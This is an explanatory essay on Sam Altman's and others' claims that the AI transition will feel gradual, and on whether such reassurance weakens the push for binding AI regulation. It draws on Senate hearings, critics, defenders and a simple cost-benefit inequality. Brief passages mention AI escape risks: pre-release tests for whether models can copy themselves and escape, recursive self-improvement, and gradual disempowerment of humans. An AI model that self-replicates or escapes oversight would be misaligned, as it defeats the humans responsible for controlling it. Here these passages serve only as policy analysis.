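# Claims that the AI transition will feel gradual and normal, and their effect on the push for regulation

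## What the gradualness claims say and how they could affect regulation

Several leaders of artificial intelligence companies, especially Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, have made gradualness claims, which are predictions that the transition to very advanced AI will come in small steps and feel manageable to the people living through it. Critics regard these claims as reassurance, meaning a message that makes an audience feel less threatened whether or not the speaker intends it, and fear that they weaken the case for AI laws. Defenders answer that the claims are accurate, or that they help prevent panic and bad rules.

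An AI model is a computer program that gains its abilities by training on large amounts of data instead of following rules written by programmers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes modern AI as "grown more than designed" in an essay reported by Fortune (2026). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches the human mind across many fields. The physicist Mark Avrum Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, and people still disagree about what counts as AGI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in most intellectual tasks. Altman's more concrete test for it, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, is whether a system would make a better US president, head of a major company or director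 of a large laboratory than any person could, even a person using AI.

### The essay and the interview

The best-known gradualness claim is Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which he published on his personal blog in June 2025. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the word "singularity" in a 2005 book. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that Kurzweil's singularity is an unmistakable break, after which machine intelligence has overtaken humanity and nobody can predict where technology will go. Altman uses the word for a transition without such a break.

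The essay opens with the claim that "the takeoff has started", meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Altman says this has so far been much less weird than one would expect, because people quickly get used to each advance. They marvel that a model can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon afterwards they wonder when it will write a novel. In this way "wonders become routine", and then become the minimum people expect. He infers that the future, though hard to imagine now, will probably feel "impressive but manageable" to those who live through it, and says that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes.

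Much of the same essay is not reassuring. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear. He says scientists already use AI to speed up AI research, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" (AI that builds better AI), and he imagines a decade of research being done in a year or even a month. He also warns that a small misalignment, a gap between what a system does and what people want from it, can do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the system. He suggests solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap and spreading it widely. He neither asks for legislation nor argues against it, though he mentions "good governance" once, in a parenthesis, and writes that society has to decide on "broad bounds" for what users may do.

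The essay combines an alarming forecast with a calm prediction about how the change will feel, and the forecast has held up better. Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could work out novel insights. By the end of November 2026, an AI had written a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so the forecast was right and, if anything, modest. But mathematicians did not treat the result as routine. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes a field in disarray.

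Altman predicted a calm transition more bluntly in an October 2025 interview with the venture capital firm a16z. In the firm's transcript, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, one of the hosts, Erik Torenberg, asks whether people should now be less convinced that AGI is close. Altman replies that AGI will come and will "go whooshing by", and that the world will change less than one would think. When he begins another sentence, the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz finishes it: "It won't actually be the singularity." Altman agrees, on the grounds that people and societies are much more adaptable than anyone supposes. A minute later he says that he expects "some really bad stuff" to happen because of the technology.

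His evidence for the whoosh is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and has to tell a machine from a human. For decades people treated it as the great milestone. Then, by Altman's account, models passed it, the world "freaked out" for a week or two, and everything went on. A month later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) used the same example and predicted that day-to-day life would "still feel surprisingly constant". The analogy is weaker than it looks, because little depended on whether a model could pass the Turing test. A system that meets Altman's own test for superintelligence would outperform presidents and chief executives at their jobs, and it would be odd if that made as little difference.

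Altman has since sounded less relaxed. In July 2026 he said humanity was now in the singularity, and on November 30 he called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people.

### Pace, experience and manageability

These statements mix three claims that are easy to confuse. The claim about pace is that capabilities grow along a smooth curve, without sudden jumps ("The singularity happens bit by bit"). The claim about experience is that life will feel normal while this happens ("surprisingly constant"). The claim about manageability is that society can adapt as it goes and keep the harm within bounds (Altman's line that society "adapts quickly").

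Programming, which Altman's essay singles out as work that "will never be the same", shows how AI could improve gradually without the transition being calm or manageable. Suppose that only the claim about pace is true, and coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own, get a little more reliable every month. For a long time they fail too often to be worth using. Then checking their work starts to take less time than doing it, and within weeks whole teams work differently. Something like this seems to have happened in December 2025. A programmer quoted by Willison (2026) wrote that programming had changed "not gradually" but in that one month, because the agents basically did not work before it and basically worked after it. If employers then shed junior staff faster than schools and benefit offices can respond, the change is neither calm nor manageable, even though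 the agents improved gradually throughout.

If only the claim about experience is true, a laboratory could find a new training method that suddenly makes its internal model much more capable, while customers keep using their agents for the same small jobs and notice nothing. Meanwhile, the agents could fill the software of banks and hospitals with flaws that no human reviewer can find, and office life would still feel normal until the first attack.

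Or suppose the transition is manageable, but it neither happens in small steps nor feels calm. The laboratory releases the improved model the next morning, programmers are terrified, and some walk out. The country copes because a licensing authority already exists and can hold the model back for three months, and an insurance scheme pays part of the lost wages.

In that last case, society copes because it already has rules. Of the three claims, only manageability would, if true, be much of a reason to delay new laws, and whether it is true depends partly on what laws there are. A confident forecast that society will adapt may therefore assume that the measures it makes seem less urgent will be in place.

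Smooth progress is also less reassuring than it sounds. Altman correctly writes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. A quantity that doubles every year will be 32 times today's level in five years and was one thirty-second of it five years ago, and this is true at any date. But each doubling also adds as much as all the earlier growth combined, so the yearly increases keep getting larger. OpenAI estimated in November 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI had been falling about 40-fold a year. At that rate, if a bill takes three years to become law, the abilities it covers will by then cost one 64,000th (40 × 40 × 40) of what they cost when it was drafted, without any sudden jump.

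Many specialists have also blurred this distinction by using "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, objected that a smooth takeoff may well take less time than a sharp one, because each generation of AI helps to build the next from early on rather than only near the end. Raemon expected policymakers who heard "slow" to conclude that they had more time.

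Altman has sometimes kept these claims separate. In 2024, Windows Central reported that he predicted an "unbelievably rapid" rate of improvement in the technology but "surprisingly little" change in society, so he did not expect the calm to come from slow progress. In a clip that Stanford published the same year as STVP's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024), he expressed doubt about whether the change would be manageable, saying he worried about the rate at which society could adapt and how long it would have to work out a new social contract. A year later, he wrote that society adapts quickly. OpenAI conceded in November 2025 that the gap between what AI can do and what most people do with it was "immense". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Altman's essay in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, suggested that life seemed normal mostly because people did not know what was possible, in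 which case the calm would last only until they found out.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that gradual progress is itself dangerous, even without any sudden event. They reason that states and economies serve human interests because they need human workers, taxpayers and citizens. As AI replaces people step by step, that need shrinks, and companies use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of further replacement. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds such scenarios implausible because they show a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, perhaps abruptly and perhaps before the technology arrives. The two papers disagree about whether people will resist if they see only small changes, which is roughly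 what worries critics of the gradualness claims too.

### How a message could slow down a law

Binding regulation means rules that carry legal force and penalties, not what companies promise or decide for themselves. On November 30, 2026, for example, OpenAI's rival Anthropic announced that it was delaying work on its next model by at least six weeks and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps may be valuable, but a company that adopts them voluntarily can also drop them. Vaguer terms can cover both binding and voluntary measures. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), for example, OpenAI called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems but acknowledged that it did not yet know how to design it.

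Regulatory urgency is how strongly the public or lawmakers believe that binding rules are needed now rather than later. It differs from support for regulation. In the a16z interview, Altman said that most regulation probably had a lot of downside, but he favoured careful safety testing for "extremely superhuman" models. Horowitz added that "we really do need to wait until we get there", or at least until the models were much closer. Neither man rejected rules altogether, but Horowitz objected to adopting them now. A listener who comes to believe that the dangerous part is far off and will approach slowly has a reason to agree with him without changing their opinion about whether regulation is good.

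OpenAI explicitly linked the pace of AI to regulation in its November 2025 recommendations, which described two schools of thought. In the first, AI is like earlier technologies, so people will have a chance to adapt and conventional policy should work. This view leads to lighter rules, and OpenAI wanted almost all uses of AI at about that year's level to face minimal additional regulatory burdens. In the second, superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, and governments will need something more inventive, mainly close cooperation between companies and the executive branches of several countries. This view does not lead to heavier statutes, because OpenAI doubted that "typical regulation" could do much in the fast case.

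The critics' worry assumes a longer causal chain, in which the message makes the public feel less threatened, the public demands less action, lawmakers give regulation lower priority, and binding law becomes less likely. Any of these steps can fail.

A message affects people's sense of threat only if they hear it, believe it and do not hear a more prominent one. Jedlička suggests that interpretation matters because people respond to what they take a situation to be, as when depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. But he also lists reactance, the urge to push back against pressure, among the forces that will shape responses to AI, and reassurance from someone who sells the product might provoke it. Normalcy bias, the tendency to read signs of danger as ordinary, works in the other direction.

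People who fear AI may not demand laws to regulate it. They may instead avoid it, trust the companies to fix it, or conclude that nothing can help. Even if they do want a law, lawmakers may not act if the issue lacks salience, the weight voters give it compared with other issues. If a large majority favours a rule but votes on the price of food, lawmakers feel little pressure to pass it. A bill can also have every lawmaker's attention and still fail for reasons unrelated to claims about how gradual the AI transition will be.

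A message can greatly change how people feel and still have a negligible effect on legislation, because effects shrink as they pass along such a chain. If a message makes ten people in every hundred stop worrying, and three of those ten also stop wanting a law, support for the law falls by three points, about the margin of error of an ordinary opinion poll. Legislators would still have to notice that drop before it could affect their decisions.

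The claims could, however, influence lawmakers directly, without changing public opinion. Lawmakers and their staff read the same essays, meet their writers and depend on companies for much of what they know about the technology. If they accept that change will be gradual, they may delay legislation even if public alarm stays the same or rises. Several kinds of evidence bear on these links, and each has its own weakness.

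| Link | Evidence that bears on it | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Message to sense of threat | Experiments that show different messages to randomly chosen groups; disaster research on how people read warnings | One reading of one text is unlike months of repetition, and a flood is easier to see than a risk from AI |
| Sense of threat to demand for action | Experiments that measure both worry and support for rules; opinion surveys | Surveys show that worry and support go together, without showing which causes which |
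| Demand for action to lawmakers' priorities | Surveys of salience; election results | Voters choose on many issues at once |
| Lawmakers' priorities to binding law | Legislative records; what companies asked lawmakers to do | Lobbying and campaign money act at the same time as messages |
| Message straight to lawmakers | Interviews with policymakers; studies of where their ideas come from | Officials may not know, or may not admit, who persuaded them |
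| The whole chain | Historical cases of official reassurance | Historians tend to remember the cases that ended badly |

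## The arguments of critics and defenders

Critics of the gradualness claims rarely set out their whole case in one place. Put together, it consists of four statements:

- Gradualness claims make people feel less threatened by AI.
- People who feel less threatened press less hard for binding regulation.
- Rules that arrive late may fail to prevent the worst harm.
- The companies that make the claims profit from the delay.

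The critics' argument would hold even if companies gained nothing from delayed regulation. Critics point to the profits from delay to explain why executives keep saying the transition will feel gradual and normal, and to warn listeners against taking such claims on trust.

### The critics' case

Altman ends his essay with the wish that humanity may scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". Mowshowitz finds it hard not to read that line, and much else in the essay, as a promise that nothing will go badly wrong, "so don't regulate me". Altman does not say this. Mowshowitz infers it from the essay's tone, citing the way Altman makes enormous changes sound small. For example, Altman assures readers that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz points out that this would have been just as true in 1000 BCE, so it would remain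 true after almost any upheaval that left people alive.

James Pethokoukis wants technology to advance faster and leans towards the gentle forecast, but in Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* he too reads Altman's essay as timed to answer public anxiety. He calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had recently predicted 20 per cent unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that 17 per cent of Americans viewed AI positively, against 56 per cent of experts. Pethokoukis writes that Altman makes radical change easier to digest by presenting superintelligence as inevitable but incremental, and that "resistance dissolves".

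A sympathiser and an opponent agree about the essay's purpose, so they are probably right about it, but they have shown only what Altman was trying to do. Nearly 600,000 people had read the essay by April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026). Even if all of them were American, that is fewer than one American in 500, so most people who encountered its message did so second-hand. Not every reader took it at face value either. The Ars Technica writer thought many of Altman's statements sounded like "hustles" or "pitches".

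To link public fear to demand for regulation, critics can cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who himself worried about excessive regulation. His *Probability Neglect* (2002) argues that when a bad outcome is easy to picture and stirs strong feelings, people ask the government to act even if the outcome is improbable. It seems to follow that a message that makes the outcome harder to picture should reduce demand for action, even if the danger has not changed. Sunstein's insurance examples fit this. People who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy flood insurance if there has been no recent flood, and the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake, then declines steadily as memories fade. An AI transition that felt normal would leave people with few vivid memories of harm. Insurance is an imperfect comparison, though, because buying it is a private decision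 rather than a political one like asking for a law. Sunstein also describes residents near a hazardous waste site who distrusted official reassurance, which shows that such messages can fail from the start.

Altman expects people to adapt to almost anything. Mowshowitz answers that people cannot adapt to some harms, such as decapitation, or to competing with something sufficiently more capable. His example is chess, where for a brief period a human and a program together could beat any program playing alone, until the human stopped adding anything. He expects other kinds of work to go the same way, which would make the comfortable period of working alongside AI a poor guide to what follows.

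He is also impatient with people who reply that the violent singularity has not happened yet, and he is right, at least about 2025. Superintelligence did not exist that year, so people who expected its arrival to be violent and people who expected a gentle transition would both have predicted a fairly ordinary 2025, and the year's calm favoured neither forecast. Calm becomes evidence only once AI systems are strong enough that the violent forecast implies visible trouble. If that forecast is right, lawmakers will learn this when the trouble is already under way.

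Late rules might also fail because people may no longer be able to enforce them. Altman suggests that a much richer world will be able to consider policies that nobody could consider before. Mowshowitz quotes the columnist Matt Yglesias, who wanted to know which policies. Mowshowitz's charitable explanation for Altman's silence is that some of the choices will require painful trade-offs, and anyone who names them early invites attack. But Mowshowitz doubts that people could still enforce a social contract once superintelligence exists. He thinks the rich might treat everyone else well, but nothing would force them to. On this view, citizens who wait for the wealth before they negotiate will have lost their leverage.

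None of this shows that a law passed now would work, and defenders make use of that gap. Mowshowitz attacks Altman's plan as a list of goals without a method, but his reply does not propose a law either. Early regulation could be as useless as late regulation, in which case delay would do no harm.

### The defence

The simplest defence is that the claims are true. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The title phrase is meant as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, because better methods change little until companies turn them into products, and products change little until people and organisations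 rearrange their work around them. They compare AI to electricity, from which factory owners gained little for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same lag in AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

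In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander doubts that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did in factories. The personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, he writes, and AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way, for example in its makers' revenue growth. His cautious middle estimate for AI is ten years, and he adds that AI could shorten this by managing its own introduction, which electricity could not do. Ten years would still be gradual compared with a sudden break, but it is only a quarter of the time the factories took. Narayanan and Kapoor object that comparing AI with the PC ignores how little most people used AI, and that a PC was expensive while a chatbot was not. But their figures come from 2024, and in July 2026 Narayanan told a conference of AI researchers, in *What will be left for us to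 work on?*, that capabilities in software engineering and in AI research itself were advancing very rapidly.

Regulation also accounts for part of the predicted slowness. Narayanan and Kapoor found that organisations making high-stakes decisions about people mostly still use simple statistical techniques that are decades old, and they think safety is a major reason. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real use. In the tests, the model had data on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which happens only after someone suspects sepsis. Regulators often enforce caution about adopting such tools, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when it supervises medical devices. The forecasts of slow adoption and a manageable transition therefore both partly assume that regulation exists.

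Other defenders accept that AI may be dangerous but argue that fear produces bad law. The policy analyst Adam Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, used "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. In his account, arguments based on fear start with a frightening outcome, claim that it will happen unless the government acts, and conclude that the government must act. His main example is violent video games. He argues that fear of the games does not justify a ban, because researchers dispute whether they cause violence, children react to them in different ways, and parents can supervise their use. Thierer prefers education, experiment and learning to cope. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, applied the label to AI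 and called 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for such panics. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, argues that, more often than not, the instinct to legislate "outruns its justification".

The video game example works because Thierer could point to data showing that youth murder, rape and robbery had fallen while the games spread. He borrows a definition of threat inflation as concern that elites raise beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". There is no such agreed analysis for superintelligence, so anyone who calls the fear a panic has already assumed that the danger is small. Learning by experiment also assumes that people will survive their mistakes and be able to correct them, which Mowshowitz denies.

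The worry about fear has better experimental support. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports that people were willing to pay no more to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in water when the risk was ten times larger. In another experiment, people demanded the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether its chance was 1 per cent or 100 per cent. If voters react to the risk of an AI catastrophe in the same way, they may push as hard for a law when the chance is one in a thousand as when it is one in ten, and lawmakers could not judge the size of the danger from the strength of the demand.

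But reassurance can make people ignore a large risk, much as alarm makes them magnify a small one, so probability neglect does not favour calm messages. Sunstein's 2002 essay also describes people who treat a risk as nonexistent although it is far from trivial over a lifetime, and regulators who are indifferent to real dangers. In the later *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein wanted to combat "hysteria and neglect" together, and noted that people protect themselves better when reminded of cases that went wrong. Information about how likely the harm is helps with both errors, but a prediction that the transition will feel manageable contains none.

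Narayanan and Kapoor object that alarm leads to concentrated control. They oppose "nonproliferation" policies, which limit how many organisations can have powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build it or banning open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce the limits. A few companies would end up supplying everyone, and attackers who found a flaw in one model could exploit it everywhere, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that alarm can create opposition. In their experience of the 2024 debate over California's AI safety bill, some opponents were companies protecting themselves, but many scholars also opposed it because they found the justification unconvincing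 and thought the government was overstepping its authority.

Defenders also hope that calm will give institutions time to adjust. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes established institutions as an important source of stability in a turbulent period, but it also calls for "dramatic institutional change", which calm alone is unlikely to bring about. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of the car, nobody thought manufacturers were responsible for safety, and that transport took more than a century to develop its present standards. Altman cites job change after the Industrial Revolution as a good example of adaptation. Workers did eventually adapt, but in Narayanan and Kapoor's account the revolution brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality, and helped give rise to socialism and Marxism.

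### What "normal" implies for the law

Altman and the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor all forecast gradual change, but their underlying views differ widely. Altman thinks superintelligence is close, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider the idea incoherent as people usually understand it. They argue that humans became powerful by using tools, so an AI system should be compared with a person who also uses AI. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They see no need for drastic measures because they expect people to remain in control and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

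Altman cannot simply use the evidence for the normal-technology framework to support his prediction of a calm transition. Electricity spread slowly because people had to rebuild factories, whereas he expects robots that build other robots and AI that speeds up AI research. Narayanan said in July 2026 that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity breaks it, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He also said he was not very worried about it, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But Altman has written that an early form of recursive self-improvement is already under way. If he is right, the reasons for expecting slow change may not last, and he needs other evidence for his prediction.

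Kapoor and colleagues group many AI chief executives with some of the industry's strongest critics. They argue that both assume what happens in the laboratory will determine what happens to society, and that both neglect the organisations and habits in between. On this reading, Altman and Mowshowitz agree about what drives the change and disagree mostly about how much harm it will do.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normal-technology view, also support regulation. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that governments "can and must" regulate new high-stakes uses as they arise, as they did after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market plunge in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. They support transparency requirements, compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They note that mining, meatpacking and steamboat companies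 competed by cutting corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. They also argue that regulation can speed up adoption. When the Federal Aviation Administration regulated small drones in 2016, the clearer rules led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots.

In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Assad Ramzan Ali argues for intervention on the grounds that, if AI is normal, governments can use tools that worked on earlier technologies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two thirds of the cloud computing market, and they also design chips, build models and invest in other AI companies. Ramzan Ali compares them with the railways, which controlled 90 per cent of the coal market at the start of the twentieth century. American states, and then the federal government, responded with laws against discriminatory pricing.

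The word "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology* can mislead people who have not read the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had to explain that their point was not "nothing to see here, move along", which is almost the phrase Mowshowitz used to sum up Altman's essay. They said that *AI as Technology* would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as exceptional. Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, treats the adjective as a rhetorical act and rejects it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows that something like AGI could replace people in much of what they do within a few decades. A lawmaker who remembers only the title could easily conclude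 that nothing needs to be done, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly deny.

### When delay costs more than early action

Most of this argument is about how large the danger is. Urgency also depends on what happens to a law's usefulness while lawmakers wait. A rule can be well worth having and still be worth postponing. Acting now is the better choice if

p × H × (r_now − r_later) > C

Here p is the chance of serious harm, and H is its size. Regulation averts a share r_now of the harm if lawmakers adopt it now and r_later if they wait. C is the extra cost of acting early, such as the useful products that a premature rule keeps off the market. The left side is the harm that early regulation averts, on average, beyond what later regulation would.

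Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.1, H is $1,000 billion, r_now is 0.5 and C is $20 billion. If regulation would still avert 0.4 of the harm after a delay (r_later = 0.4), acting early gains 0.1 × 1,000 × (0.5 − 0.4) = $10 billion. That is less than the extra cost of $20 billion, so lawmakers should wait. If delay cuts the share to 0.1, acting early gains 0.1 × 1,000 × (0.5 − 0.1) = $40 billion, and they should act now. The danger is the same in both cases, but the answer changes when r_later falls below 0.3.

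Waiting can also make a law better. If lawmakers learned enough during the delay to avert 0.6 of the harm, early action would do worse by 10 even if it cost nothing extra. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to take this seriously. A rule that labels all of insurance or hiring as high-risk treats a program that reads scanned forms like one that decides who gets a job. A rule that ignores the difference between companies that train models and companies that build products on them can give the trainers duties they cannot carry out.

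The three claims from the previous section affect this calculation differently. If the transition is manageable, p or H is smaller. If capabilities grow at a steady pace, r_later may stay close to r_now, because lawmakers can watch a problem develop and respond in time. The claim that life will feel normal can change only what people believe about these quantities. If Altman's message persuaded the public that p was 0.04, the gain from acting early would appear to be 16 in the case where delay cripples the law. That is less than the extra cost of 20, so waiting would look sensible. If p were really 0.1, the gain would be 40, and waiting would mean an average loss of 20.

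r_later can fall steeply even when change feels smooth, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's account of social media. TikTok's success pushed its competitors towards feeds that rely more on recommendation algorithms, researchers could not settle how much harm the algorithms did, and regulators were slow to act. No single event showed that a feed had failed, whereas a car crash can be traced to the manufacturer. Open-weight AI models add another problem, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them.

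Falling training costs also weaken some rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that as training gets cheaper, monitoring data centres becomes less practical. They mean this as an objection to licensing, but it also implies that if licensing can work at all, it works best early. They would reply that it hardly works now. If licences averted 15% of the harm today and 10% later, acting early would avert only 5 percentage points more. Much of their dispute with supporters of licensing is therefore about how much of the harm licensing would avert now (r_now).

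Some measures raise r_later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a duty to report AI incidents costs 2, and that what regulators learn from the reports raises r_later from 0.1 to 0.3. That improvement is worth 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 20. It also reduces the advantage of passing the full law early from 40 to 20, which no longer exceeds the extra cost. So a legislature that wants to wait on the large rules has good reason to pass the small ones first. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend much the same thing, but because they think incident reporting and early warning systems will help however AI turns out.

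Narayanan and Kapoor would object to giving p any value. They argue that there is no record of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, so estimates of AI catastrophe are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. The objection is serious, because lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the gain in the urgent case from 40 to 4, and anyone can get the answer they like by choosing p. Because the probabilities are unknown, they conclude that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is correct. In a footnote to his 2002 essay, Sunstein suggests that when nobody can assign probabilities, people might do well to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. That would favour early restrictions if the worst case is losing control of AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that concentrating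 control can itself make catastrophe more likely, so maximin gives no clear answer until people agree on what the worst case is.

The inequality is useful even without numbers because it shows which claims bear on urgency. Anyone arguing for delay has to give a reason to think a later law will work nearly as well as an early one.

### Who gains from calm and who gains from alarm

Altman's interest in lighter rules makes his forecast weaker evidence, though it does not make the forecast false. Daniel Faggella, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the singularity to be brutal but does not blame Altman for predicting a gentle one, because the incentives make it hard for him to say otherwise. As an invented example, suppose a listener thinks that a gentle and a rough transition are equally likely, and that an AI executive would predict a gentle one 90 per cent of the time if it were coming and 80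 per cent of the time if it were not. The executive's prediction should raise the listener's confidence in a gentle transition only from 50 to about 53 per cent. An informed observer with nothing at stake might make a false prediction of calm only 20 per cent of the time, so the same prediction from that observer should raise the listener's confidence to about 82 per cent. The slow spread of electric power is equally good evidence whether Altman or someone else cites it.

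Warnings deserve the same scepticism. A company that calls its product a threat to civilisation is also calling it extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors and customers. Fear can also produce rules that suit large companies. A licence costing $20 million a year (an invented figure) would hardly affect a company with billions in revenue but would force a ten-person start-up to close. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about concentrated markets applies here, and Thierer counted special interests and industry infighting among the reasons pessimism dominates debates about the internet.

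A company can also profit from alarm and reassurance at the same time. Investors can learn from Altman's essay that superintelligence is near, and legislators can learn that it will be manageable. But a critic who treats every warning as hype and every reassurance as lobbying can explain anything a company says, so no statement can count against the theory. The policies that companies request from lawmakers are a better test. A firm that wants to shut out smaller rivals has reason to ask for licences with high fixed costs, while one that wants time will prefer voluntary standards. If a firm accepts duties that cost it more than they cost its competitors, it probably believes its own warnings.

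## What AI companies said and what they asked of lawmakers, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing system covering the most powerful AI models. Two years later, when the chairman of another Senate committee asked him about "heavy-handed prior approval" by the government, he said that would be "disastrous". This reversal came a month before his essay on the gentle singularity. OpenAI has since gone back to asking for binding rules, though weaker ones than Altman proposed in 2023.

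### The two Senate hearings

Altman told the 2023 hearing that AI creates serious risks and that government intervention would be critical as models grew more powerful. Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make. Altman proposed three, according to the rush transcript published by Hendrix (2023). A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves and escape. Independent experts would audit the results. Altman also agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence.

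Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) called regulation "essential", but only suggested that the government "should consider" licensing or registration, with incentives for companies to comply. He also wanted strict rules to apply to later systems. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, Altman replied that the models then available did not need one, and that he had in mind the approach to AGI, which "may take a long time". Hirono objected that the harms would be major by then. Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the same distinction in their essay on governing superintelligence. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, they warned against diluting the focus on the most powerful systems by holding much weaker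 technology to similar standards.

Altman used gradual change as an argument for regulation that day. Senator Chris Coons asked how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release. Altman answered that releasing weak and imperfect systems early gives people, institutions and Congress time to understand the technology and work out what rules it needs. He thought that building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once would go badly. Christina Montgomery of IBM was the calmest company witness. She called AI "just a tool" and said the systems were within human control. She opposed a new agency but asked Congress for rules on high-risk uses, including compulsory impact assessments.

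OpenAI opposed an AI safety bill well before Altman's essay. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits of the most advanced models, incident reports, safety protocols before release and whistleblower protections. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* reports that OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and he did. The article acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a single state making such rules.

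By May 2025 the United States had a new president, and the Senate's attitude to AI had changed. The Senate had titled its 2023 hearing "Oversight of A.I." and called the 2025 one "Winning the AI Race". Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, described SB 1047 as a California DMV (the state office that registers cars) for AI models, and asked how harmful it would be if America copied the European Union's approval process. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarised this as a rejection of any duty on developers to vet their systems before release, which is broader than what Cruz asked. Cruz's question was also leading, but a licence required before a model's release is a form of prior approval, and in 2023 Altman had put one at the top of his list of proposals.

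Altman's other answers that day were less absolute. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed NIST, the federal institute that writes technical standards, to set standards for AI. The heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave said yes, as did Microsoft's president. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense, and he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) described his testimony as very different from his 2023 appearance.

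Altman's written *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), however, described rapid change. He expressed confidence that AGI would arrive during President Trump's term, and said computers had once needed 20 years to beat humans at a new benchmark but now needed one or two. He called the future "almost unimaginably bright", gave new risks a short paragraph, and urged Congress to support more chips, energy and data centres so that American AI would prevail over an authoritarian rival. He did not ask for a safety law. A listener could have concluded that superintelligence was close and that regulation would make America lose the race to build it, which is a very different reason for delay from the one critics find in the June 2025 essay.

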